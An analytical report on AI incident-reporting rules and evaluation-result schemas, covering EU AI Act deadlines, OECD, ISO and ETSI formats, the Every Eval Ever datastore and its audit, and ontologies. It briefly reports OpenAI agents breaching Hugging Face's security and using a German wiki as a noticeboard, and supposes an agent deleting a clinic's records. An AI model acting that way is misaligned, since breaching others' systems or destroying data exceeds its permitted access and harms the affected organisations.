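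A company may report an event it did not have to, so a notification does not show that the event met the legal definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both companies and lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

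OpenAI's other cases show how unclear it is which incidents must be reported. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a German wiki as their noticeboard (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 2026). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a blog post for a training firm, argues that the wiki incident fits none of the Act's four outcomes. OpenAI filed no formal report for another security incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

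OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", by which it means conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Hugging Face breach would fit that description. This definition gives "serious incident" a third meaning, alongside the OECD's and the EU's. GovAI recommends the broader step of mandatory reporting for near misses and for incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

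### What the forms ask for

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a form with 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The filer may leave out the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A complete report on the clinic could therefore omit both developers, the model's version and the date of the incident.

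The form's treatment of disputes over cause is sensible. Filers can choose several relationships, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", and BSI notes that the framework is not meant to prove causation. If Developer A selected "human error" because of the agent's permissions and B selected "direct cause" for the model, a program could detect the disagreement. It could not compute how long the clinic went without its records, because the form has a field for when an incident first occurred but none for when it ended.

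The ISO draft currently has 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and other. The largest category describes the harm. Garris presents the draft as a minimally sufficient set that should stay compatible with the OECD's form. The drafters have compared it with reporting systems for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and unsafe consumer products, and with the EU and Californian laws.

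The draft doesn't specify who is responsible for reporting, which criteria make an event reportable, who should receive the reports, or who should run a reporting system. These omissions make it easier for countries with different laws to adopt the draft, but they limit what the shared fields can achieve. If one country required reports of near misses and another required reports only of deaths, the first might receive 400 reports in a year and the second three, even if both used the 36 elements. Software could merge the two files perfectly, but the totals would be almost useless for judging which country's AI systems were safer.

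The standard is also some way off. In June 2026, ISO's project page for *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, with a draft from a working group. It still has to go through a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft, so the number of elements may change. Garris gives October 2027 as the target date.

### The EU's two templates

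The European Commission has separate templates for the EU AI Act's two reporting duties. It published the template for high-risk systems under Article 73 in draft with guidance, took comments until 7 November 2025, and sought to align it with the OECD's framework. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the template's five sections, starting with administrative information and data about the system.

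Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The law firm A&O Shearman gives the example of financial companies, which already report major computer failures on standard forms.

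The Commission originally expected these rules to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* both give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Neither mentions Article 73 by name, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

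The second template is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55 (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires reports only "without undue delay", but the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign, specifies contents and deadlines. Reports must include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, among other things (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Signatories must file within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

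Hennis points out that the Code, unlike the Act, mentions near misses three times. Signatories use information about them to identify risks and to decide when to reassess their safety plans, but do not have to report near misses to the regulator. A developer that follows the Code therefore needs to distinguish near misses from incidents in its internal records.

### ETSI's record, read closely

The most detailed published attempt to make these fields machine-readable is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (TS 104 158-2, 2026), from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. It turns the OECD's 29 criteria into a record with 30 fields, adding one for the version of the specification. The version field is required, along with the seven fields the OECD requires.

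The specification describes the record twice, first in prose and then as a JSON schema in an annex marked "normative", meaning that it is binding. ETSI treats the PDF as the authoritative copy. The schema in the PDF is not valid JSON. Even if one ignores the line breaks that come from the page layout, the first error is in the fourth field:

```
"enum": [
  "direct cause"
  "contributing factor",
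```

The schema is missing a comma after its first value. A standard JSON parser stops at that error and returns nothing, so a program cannot use the schema to check any part of a record. More commas are missing later, two values lack closing quotation marks, and the date's day, month and year are blank. The web addresses of the schema and of the JSON Schema version it follows are still marked "tbd". ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), which specifies a directory of incident resources, contains a second schema that does not parse either.

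A programmer could fix the punctuation in a few minutes, but different programmers could fix it differently. Five fields, including the one for whether the incident is linked to the AI model, have the type `{true, false} "string"`, which probably means a tick box followed by an explanation. One developer might store only `true` or `false`, and another only text. Both would have working schemas and could claim to follow the standard, but each schema would reject the other developer's reports.

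Suppose the two developers do agree on a repair that changes only the punctuation. Developer B could then write up the clinic as follows, using ETSI's prose as its guide:

```
{
  "AICIECCversion": "1.0.1",
  "AICIECCtitle": "Agent deleted a clinic's client records",
  "AICIECCincidentDescription": "No access from 09:00 to 15:00 on 3 March",
  "AICIECCsystemRelationship": ["direct cause", "contributing factor"],
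  "AICIECCsubmitterInformation": "Developer B, reports@developer-b.example",
  "AICIECCincidentMaterial": "https://developer-b.example/0412",
  "AICIECCseverity": "Incident",
  "AICIECCharmType": ["economic/property", "loss of access to records"]
}
```

Four of the eight entries would fail the check:

- **System relationship.** The prose allows one or more values, and B has named the model as the direct cause and its own agent as a contributing factor. The schema accepts a single value. If B keeps only "direct cause", the reader loses the part of the account that concerns B's own product.
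- **Submitter information.** The prose asks for a name, a physical address and a usable email address. The schema accepts only one of six labels, such as "AI system developer or provider", so a report that passes the check cannot identify the party that filed it.
- **Severity.** The prose ignores capital letters. A JSON Schema validator compares values character by character and rejects "Incident" because the list has "incident".
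- **Harm type.** The prose allows free text alongside the listed values, and the schema does not.

Even a value copied exactly from the prose can fail. All four values for the breadth of the AI system's deployment contain "e.g." in the prose but "e.g.," in the schema, so any of them copied from the prose will fail because it lacks the comma.

The severity list contains a different kind of error. The OECD's five grades are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, while ETSI's are serious hazard, hazard, incident, serious incident and incident. Someone most likely typed "incident" where "disaster" belonged. Because the schema rejects free text, a filer reporting a disaster would have to enter "serious incident", and a program that searched the records for disasters would find none.

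The repeated value can also corrupt a ranking. A program that sorts incidents by severity might rank each value by its position in the list. In many programming languages, a lookup table built this way keeps only the last position of a repeated value, so an ordinary incident would get rank 5 and a serious incident rank 4. The clinic's six-hour outage would then appear above an event in which someone died. The program would also rank hazards above serious hazards, because ETSI reversed the first two grades.

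Some faults in the schema produce no error message. The required field for supporting material should contain a link to evidence, but its description is copied from the field for the system's developer. A filer who relied on the schema would enter a company name, and the check would accept it because any text is valid there. The schema also misspells the name of the field for incidents involving several AI systems, adding an extra "A". Validators accept unknown fields by default, so a record with the correct spelling would pass without any check on that field, and a program looking for the misspelt name would find nothing. The field for quantifying harm accepts the words "economic losses" or "quantification" but no numbers, so the eleven missed appointments could be recorded only in free text. The schema does not require a record to be a set of fields, so a file containing only the number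 0.31 would pass.

ETSI's definitions have a similar mismatch. Part 1 takes its definition of a serious hazard from the OECD and of a serious incident from the EU. An event that could plausibly do serious harm to a community is therefore a serious hazard. If that harm happens, the event is a serious incident only if it meets one of the EU's criteria, which do not mention communities.

ETSI published both parts in March 2026 as first editions, and a corrected version could fix nearly all of these errors. A published example record and a program that checks it against the schema would have exposed most of them.

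### Fixed lists and free text

The conflict between ETSI's prose and its schema reflects a trade-off. If filers must choose from a fixed list, a program can count the answers immediately, but the list contains only the categories its writers thought of. The OECD's list of AI tasks has entries for chatbots, forecasting and recognising objects, and none that plainly fits an agent running commands in a clinic's database. ETSI's schema also drops "content generation", so a filer reporting on an image generator would have to choose a task that does not describe the system or leave the field empty.

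A list of categories can be too detailed or too short. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be informative. They also observe that a list of AI methods from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list keeps it useful but makes incident counts harder to compare across years. If the OECD added "agent acting in other software" in 2028, the count for that category would rise from zero that year, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the problem itself was new.

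Free text avoids both difficulties, but a person or a language model has to sort the answers before anyone can count them. Researchers also have to test whether two sorters would give the same event the same label.

A record can include both. The OECD's form does this for most of its lists by adding "other (specify)", and a schema can do it with two fields:

```
"harm_type": ["economic/property", "other"],
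"harm_type_other": "loss of access to records"
```

A program counts the values in the first field and stores the text in the second. If "loss of access" keeps appearing in the second field, the maintainers can add it to the list and use the stored text to relabel older records, so that counts stay comparable across years. This works only if filers who choose "other" describe the event usefully, and those who would rather not describe it can write very little.

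A collection can also apply several lists to the same incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts lists that classify harms and technical causes, and others that originally classified risks. The list of technical causes marks each label as "known" or "potential", which would suit the clinic, where the cause is in dispute. Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety useful because people use the lists to answer different questions, but they think conflicting definitions cause friction because definitions determine legal duties. Nobody has applied any of these lists to the whole database.

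### When repeated failures count as one incident

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The number of incidents depends on what counts as one incident.

Suppose the same fault in Developer B's agent deletes client records at twenty clinics over three days, through 26 separate commands. The table compares this hypothetical case with OpenAI's two cases.

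| Unit | Twenty clinics | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations or sites affected | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents taking part | 20 copies of one product | About 700 | 3,103 |
| Actions | 26 deletions | More than 17,000 | 14,666 edits |

The figures for Hugging Face come from Mission Local and KQED, and those for the wiki come from ABC Color, which cites four outside researchers. OpenAI could honestly report one incident at Hugging Face or 700, and Developer B could report one fault or twenty incidents. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", so the twenty clinics can count as one incident. But it gives no rule for when a series ends, so it is unclear whether the fault would count as a new incident if it came back a month after the fix.

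Whether an event is counted as one incident or two can also determine whether it is reportable, because California's threshold for a catastrophic risk applies to a single incident. Suppose a model's error seriously injures 30 people at one hospital and 30 at another. Counted as one incident, the 60 injuries pass the threshold of 50. Counted as two, neither incident does. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the threshold as more than 50 deaths and does not mention serious injuries. On that reading, the event would not pass the threshold under either count. Developers can benefit from splitting an event to avoid a report, or from merging incidents to lower an annual total they have to publish. A fixed counting rule would remove that choice.

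The rule also affects deadlines. If the twenty clinics count as one incident, a 15-day limit starts when Developer B learns of the first, and the other nineteen become updates to the same report. If they count as twenty, B has twenty deadlines and may file twenty nearly identical reports.

A sensible compromise would be to create one record for each organisation harmed and link the records that share a cause. A reader could then count either twenty affected clinics or one fault from the same data. The numbers of agents and actions would be numeric fields, since 17,000 records of single actions would not be useful. The links would need to be easy to change, because investigators may take months to find the cause. Investigators would also need to know which agents belonged to which test or product, and GovAI's recommendations include more reliable ways of attributing agents.

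The 30 fields of ETSI's incident record, listed in Part 2, do not yet include one for the unique identifier that Part 1 defines for each incident. No field links one record to another or states how many times the event occurred, so a report on twenty clinics could look the same as a report on one.

Without identifiers, a program has to infer from similarity which records belong together. Twenty reports from twenty clinics would share an agent, a type of failure and nearly the same date, so a program checking for duplicates could easily merge them into a single incident.

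## Schemas for evaluation results and what they revealed when used

The most developed schema for evaluation results is Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. Unlike ETSI's incident schema, which does not yet parse, it has been used heavily. By May 2026 its public datastore held more than 200,000 results, enough to show what people enter when the schema gives them a choice.

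### One record, block by block

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a shortened record of a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score comes from HELM Capabilities, a suite of benchmarks that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs with its own harness, HELM. The table shows the entry for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam.

| Block | Field | Value |
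|---|---|---|
| Source | `source_type` | `documentation` |
| Source | `source_organization_name` | `crfm` |
| Source | `evaluator_relationship` | `third_party` |
| Harness | `eval_library` | `helm`, version `unknown` |
| Model | `id` | `openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20` |
| Model | `inference_platform` | `unknown` |
| Settings | `generation_config` | Absent |
| Metric | `lower_is_better` | `false` |
| Metric | `min_score`, `max_score` | 0.0, 1.0 |
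| Metric | `score` | 0.713 |
| Per-item data | `detailed_evaluation_results` | Absent |

The source block covers who produced the score and how the record came about. `documentation` means a contributor took the score from a leaderboard or paper. The alternative, `evaluation_run`, means the score came from a local run of the test. `third_party` means CRFM is independent of OpenAI.

Sources differ on the permitted values of that last field. Batzner and colleagues list first-party, third-party and "self", meaning the people who contributed the record. Reuel and colleagues list first-party, third-party and "collaborative". Under Batzner and colleagues' list, a developer that tests its own model and uploads the result is both "first-party" and "self". The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a digest of 79 open comments on the schema from July 2026, lists inconsistent use of this field as an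 unresolved issue.

The model block identifies the exact snapshot of GPT-4o and should also state how it was accessed. Contributors use `inference_platform` for a remote service, such as OpenAI's, and `inference_engine` for software on their own machines, along with its version. The access route is unknown in this record, which matters because the same model can return different answers on different hosts.

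The settings block would hold the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) in an answer. GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning before answering the MMLU-Pro questions, so a low token limit could have cut off some answers, but a reader of this record can't tell whether that happened.

According to the metric block, higher is better and the maximum is 1, so GPT-4o's 0.713 means it got 71.3% of the questions right. The same record has a "Mean score" entry of 0.634, which averages the suite's benchmarks. No field marks it as an average, and one contributor complained in the review that software has to guess which entries are averages. A program that didn't recognize HELM's average would count it as another benchmark.

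Results for individual questions go in a companion file, with one line per question. A line can hold the prompt, the correct answer, the model's output, the way the software extracted an answer from it, and the score. The format also covers long conversations and agents' tool calls. Each line can include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the prompt and the correct answer, so that two files can be matched by the content of their questions. The GPT-4o record has no companion file.

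### Few required fields, permanent records

Batzner and colleagues gathered structured comments from about 40 researchers and less structured feedback from about 110 more. They included a field if at least one existing harness or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. Few of the fields are compulsory. Stricter requirements would have excluded most published results, because the original evaluators never recorded the details or nobody can now find them. A valid record can therefore omit nearly everything of interest, as the GPT-4o record does.

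However, the schema rejects any top-level field it does not define, so a misspelt top-level name causes an error, which it would not in ETSI's schema.

Every record gets its own random identifier. Batzner and colleagues chose not to treat records with the same model, benchmark and settings as the same evaluation, because records often lack the settings that would distinguish two runs. The developer that ran a coding test ten times and got scores up to 0.31 could therefore file ten records, and the datastore would keep them all, but the developer isn't required to file more than one.

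This choice leaves whoever analyses the data to find duplicates. The validation software warns about likely duplicates but accepts them. Identifiers have also gone wrong. According to the review, the ARC Easy and ARC Challenge benchmarks once produced the same file name. A contributor also pointed out that the readable identifier includes the record's creation time, so the same result submitted twice would look like two evaluations.

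Contributors cannot edit a record once the datastore has accepted it. To correct one, they add a new record, and the maintainers mark the old one as superseded. A record filed in error stays in the datastore with a retraction flag and a reason. Readers can therefore repeat any analysis that used the old number, and a developer can't quietly replace a bad score with a better one. When two methodologically valid results conflict, the maintainers keep both and do not rule on which is correct. They had not yet faced a real dispute when they published these rules.

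### Converters and a hidden default

The project's three converters handle logs from HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each has to interpret the logs as well as rename their fields.

HELM stores information about a run in several files, which the converter combines. If the optional file of summary statistics is missing, the record may contain no overall scores. For lm-eval-harness, the converter fills in `lower_is_better` by reversing `higher_is_better`. Inspect AI lists the standard error next to the scores, and the converter stores it as the uncertainty of a score rather than as a separate measure.

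If a log has no numeric score for a question, the lm-eval-harness converter by default records a score of 0.0 and marks the answer as incorrect. Readers could mistake this gap in the log for an error by the model. The default conflicts with the project's own rule for settings, under which a missing value must stay visibly missing.

### Same label, different numbers

LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 from HELM and 48.8 from lm-eval-harness. The schema handles this case as intended, since both scores are valid records and a program can trace the gap to the harnesses by comparing the `eval_library` fields. However, the schema doesn't indicate which score better reflects what the model knows.

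Perplexity is a subtler case. To compute it, software adds up the model's loss over a text, meaning the penalty for every token that the model failed to expect, and then averages and exponentiates. If *L* is the total loss:

```
perplexity per token = exp(L / number of tokens)
perplexity per word  = exp(L / number of words)
```

Batzner and colleagues compared two evaluation tools on the same text, WikiText. Both tools computed the same total loss for each model and differed only in the number they divided it by.

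| Model | Per token | Per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

The last column, tokens per word, is the ratio of the logarithms of the other two. Llama-2 splits the text into more tokens, so the same total loss gives it a lower perplexity per token. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama-2's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word.

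Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it, but perplexity can be measured in different ways. Someone who compared a published 5.47 for the original Llama-2 with their own 8.79 for a compressed copy, without noticing that the measures differed, would conclude that compression had raised perplexity by 61%, even if the copy were perfect. Every Eval Ever avoids this by storing the measures under different names. Its converter assigns the right name automatically for lm-eval-harness logs, but contributors who enter results by hand have to choose it themselves.

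Reports of agent results should also include the scaffold, the software that feeds the model its instructions and runs its tool calls, because it affects the score. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% in CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% against 42.2% in Claude Code. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 both scored 45.1%, but one cost about $1.00 per task and the other $0.70.

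### Re-running three models

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether shared records help explain failed replications. They re-ran three open models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and converted both HELM's official results and their own to the schema. For each of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, they matched questions by a hash of their content and counted how often the official and re-run scores were equal.

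In 39 of the 42 comparisons, the questions matched. The other three all came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and local runs each had 1,000 questions, numbered identically, but not one question was the same. HELM builds a table of product pairs, draws a sample with a fixed random seed, and numbers the results. A newer version of pandas, a data library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. If the researchers had matched questions by number, they would have compared answers to unrelated questions and might well have attributed the disagreement to the model.

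On a benchmark of synthetic reasoning problems, Pythia scored 0 in the official HELM run and low but above 0 in a local run. The official record contained empty answers. HELM's files showed that the model had generated text, but every answer began with a line break. HELM treated the line break as the signal to stop and discarded the rest. The official run had used the hosting company Together.ai, and the local one used Hugging Face's software. The shared record was enough to locate the problem, but finding the cause required HELM's original files and source code.

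On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, official and local scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. This is probably just randomness, because the benchmark has a high temperature. If a run scores 1 on a question with probability *p*, two independent runs agree with probability:

```
p² + (1 − p)²
```

If the model gets a question right one time in ten, two independent answers will be both right or both wrong 82% of the time. If it gets the question right one time in fifty, the figure is 96%. Agreement of around 92% is therefore expected on a test where most questions are very hard for the model. The match with theory isn't exact, since HELM's official file contains one answer per question and the local run produced five.

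Some smaller disagreements, mostly from Pythia, remain unexplained. The test also covered only small open models, which anyone can run at home. For a model available only through its developer's service, an outsider could compare scores the same way but might have no original files to check.

### What contributors leave blank

Batzner and colleagues calculated the fill rate of each field within each of the datastore's 31 formats and then averaged across formats.

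| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source link or dataset repository | 96% |
| Standard identifier of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Model size (number of parameters) | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give a format with a few dozen results the same weight as one with 100,000. Reporting is much less complete when counted by individual results, over 98% of which lack an inference platform. Much of the difference is due to alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, which supplies about 71% of the results. Papers often print a table of scores with few settings beside it.

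About 81% of results omit the platform, and another 18% list it as "unknown". These mean nearly the same thing to a person, but a program that counts filled fields will count "unknown" as an answer unless it is written to exclude that value. By July, the project had not decided whether "unknown" should be the standard entry for every type of field.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a public website that combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models and flags what is missing or inconsistent. They then applied the same checks to the whole collection. At that point it had 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, fewer than half of the results in the datastore.

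The main check is whether a record contains the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A result fails this check if any required setting is blank.

| Measure | Number examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% |
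| Basic settings filled in by developers | 180 model-benchmark pairs with both kinds of evaluator | 0.0% |
| Basic settings filled in by independent evaluators | The same 180 pairs | 16.6% |
| Scores with a single reporter | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs | 98.2% |
| Scores more than 5% of the scale apart | 181 groups with several organisations reporting the same metric | 51.9% |

The check ignores the random seed and the hardware, so a result can pass it without being repeatable. Pythia's scores on the synthetic reasoning test changed with the host, even though the temperature was recorded as 0 and the token limit as 20.

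The website also measures how well each benchmark is documented, using 28 fields. The median benchmark has 10.7% of them, or about three. This low figure largely reflects which benchmarks Reuel and colleagues had descriptions for, rather than how well benchmark authors documented their work. Most of the information comes from cards that a language model compiles from papers and repositories. For GPT-5, benchmarks with cards averaged 93% of the fields and the rest averaged 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median falls among those without one.

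The true share of scores with a single reporter is probably somewhat below 98.2%, though still very high. Software has to recognise that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" are the same benchmark before it can count reporters. If it treats them as two benchmarks, a score with two reporters looks like two scores with one reporter each. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen names of each kind by hand and found that their software had correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Scores on popular benchmarks more often come from several organisations. On MMLU-Pro, 41.4% of 401 models have scores from at least two.

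Scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters, and in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric. The second figure seems a more useful measure of disagreement, because scores on different metrics can't meaningfully disagree.

Some of those disagreements are large. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reported scores run from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Other disagreements can come from only a few answers. On a benchmark with 63 questions, four answers that go the other way are enough to cross the 5% threshold.

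### Concealment, habit or collection

The audit checks whether a field in the shared record has a value, not whether the developer published that value anywhere, so the gap between 0.0% and 16.6% doesn't show that developers hide their settings.

The GPT-4o record has no settings because the contributor took the scores from CRFM's leaderboard page, even though CRFM is an independent evaluator with a strong history of openness. HELM's log files contain temperatures and token limits, and the HELM converter copies them. A developer that stated its temperature in an appendix would also appear not to have disclosed it if a contributor copied only its table of results.

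The way results enter the datastore probably favours independent evaluators, many of whom use harnesses with converters that fill in the settings automatically. Developers tend to announce scores in blog posts and reports, and somebody has to copy them by hand. The labels are also imperfect. LLM Stats, a site that gathers scores from many places, supplied about 3,000 results, and in July contributors were still working on a fix to label each one by who had actually run the test. If a large share of the developers' results came through a site that doesn't publish temperatures, their fill rate would be 0.0% no matter how open the developers were.

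Habit must also explain many of the blanks. Independent evaluators have no obvious reason to hide the temperature, yet they left 83.4% of the basic settings empty for the same 180 pairs. For agents, the evaluation plan and the run limits were missing from every result, whoever reported it. When nobody fills in a field, the most likely explanation is that evaluators do not record the information in that form. In *How to use Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition now asks model developers for these details. Jan Batzner, who co-led the schema, expects reporting to change once the community has a standard, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Fill rates over the next few years will test that prediction.

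Evaluators have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises them to specify the configurations they tested but to hold back anything that could enable misuse or undermine the test. This could justify keeping the prompts of a bioweapons evaluation secret, but it can hardly justify leaving out the model's temperature setting on a mathematics exam.

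Developers could still be concealing information, although it would be odd to conceal temperature and token limits. A developer who wanted to make its model look better would gain more by omitting how many attempts it made or which tools the model had. It would gain most where nobody else had run the test. Scores that only the developer has reported are most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), where the scaffold can change the result by 35 points. The share on safety benchmarks is 0.8%, which could mean that developers' safety claims get independent checks or that developers publish few safety scores.

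The audit also doesn't show whether the developer's score was the higher one when scores disagreed, which would bear directly on motive. Its test for disagreement subtracts the lowest score from the highest, so it measures only the size of the gap. If developers' scores were consistently higher, especially where the settings were blank, the case for concealment would be much stronger.

Checking the developers' original publications for the 180 pairs would largely settle the matter. If most of them state the settings, the gap comes from how people collected the records. If few do, and the omissions are unrelated to how well the model did, habit is the better explanation. Until someone checks, I consider collection and habit the most likely explanations. Readers can use game-theoretic models of withholding to decide when to treat a blank as bad news, but those models apply only when the filer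 chose to leave it blank.

### Releasing every answer

A developer could fill in every setting and still publish a misleading average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its score whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Its schema stores the original question separately from the version the model received, which matters because harnesses often reword questions or add examples.

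Individual answers can reveal faults in a benchmark that don't show up in average scores. One way to find them is to check whether models that do well on the rest of the test also get a given question right, as they usually should if the question is sound. On one MMLU question, the correlation between answering correctly and scoring well on the rest of the test was 0.84. On others it was near zero or negative, meaning that stronger models did no better or even worse, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

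One result concerns a test of simple deduction from bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises. A typical question lists which animals fear which others, identifies Emily as a wolf, and asks what she fears. When the researchers grouped questions by which models tended to get them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models therefore differed partly in which animal they tended to name, rather than in how well they reasoned. Fields for temperature or harness would not have revealed this.

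Published questions and answers can end up in training data, after which the benchmark measures memorization. The paper replies that developers also need to know which questions exist to filter them out, and that evaluators can delay a release or restrict access. This only partly solves the problem, because a developer that wants a higher score has little reason to filter. Some benchmark questions will probably have to stay private, with per-question scores published under anonymous identifiers.

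Publishing results costs little, since evaluators have already generated the answers and mainly need to convert, check and upload them. Repeating the tests costs far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running everything in their datastore would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices, under assumptions they consider conservative.

### Scores on the model's own page

Every Eval Ever took its development process and governance style from Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets. Hugging Face's Community Evals, also launched in February 2026, aims instead to put scores where people choose models. Anyone can propose a score for a model by submitting a small file to the model's page, and the score then also appears on the benchmark's leaderboard. The only required fields are the dataset, the task and the value. A badge shows whether the score came from the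 model's author, the community or an independent check.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that copies each score into Hugging Face's format and links back to the full record, so readers can still look up the settings. It handles four benchmarks so far. Before submitting, it checks for existing scores and labels each new one as ready, already present, in conflict, or without a matching model page. It compares scores by dataset and task alone, so two honestly reported results from different harnesses, like LLaMA 65B's, would count as a conflict, and a person would have to open both records to learn why they differ.

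EvalEval gives a verified checkmark to organisations that submit results through their own Hugging Face account. The checkmark confirms who submitted a score, but a developer's unusually favourable score would get the same mark as a careful one. Model authors can reject a score that someone proposes for their model on Hugging Face, or hide one already on its page, but they can't do this in the Every Eval Ever datastore.

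## Formal ontologies and translation between vocabularies

Every Eval Ever and ETSI's incident record are both schemas, so software can use them to check a record but not to draw conclusions from it. An ontology defines its terms in logic, so software can use it to draw some conclusions. The other option is to keep the existing vocabularies and translate between them, using either a table that people maintain or a language model.

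### Statements and rules

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), breaks information into statements with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. Here are three statements about the clinic whose client records an agent deleted:

```
:event-1   :involvedAgent       :agent-7 .
:event-1   :cutOffFromRecords   :clinic-1 .
:agent-7   :runsOn              :model-a .
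```

A companion language, RDF Schema, expresses rules about the relations themselves:

```
:cutOffFromRecords   rdfs:subPropertyOf   :harmed .
:harmed              rdfs:domain          :Incident .
:harmed              rdfs:range           :HarmedParty .
```

The first rule means that an event that cuts someone off from their records harms them. Under the second, anything that harms someone is an incident, and under the third, whoever it harms is a harmed party. A program called a reasoner can apply these rules to the statements and derive three new ones:

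1. Event 1 harmed clinic 1.
2. Event 1 is an incident.
3. Clinic 1 is a harmed party.

Nobody entered any of these. An authority that searches for harmed parties will find the clinic even if Developer B's report doesn't use that term. A search of a flat record containing `"cut_off": "clinic-1"` would find nothing unless a programmer had written the same rule into the search software. Another authority's programmer might write a different rule, whereas an ontology's rules are published with its terms.

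The Web Ontology Language (OWL) adds stronger rules. It can express that two categories have no members in common, or that two identifiers refer to the same thing. Suppose Developer A files its own report on the event under the identifier `a-031`:

```
:a-031      rdf:type           :NearMiss .
:a-031      owl:sameAs         :event-1 .
:NearMiss   owl:disjointWith   :Incident .
```

A reasoner can now detect that the two developers' reports contradict each other, although each is consistent on its own. It cannot determine which developer is wrong. Someone also has to establish that the two reports describe the same event, and a mistaken link would attribute one clinic's losses to another.

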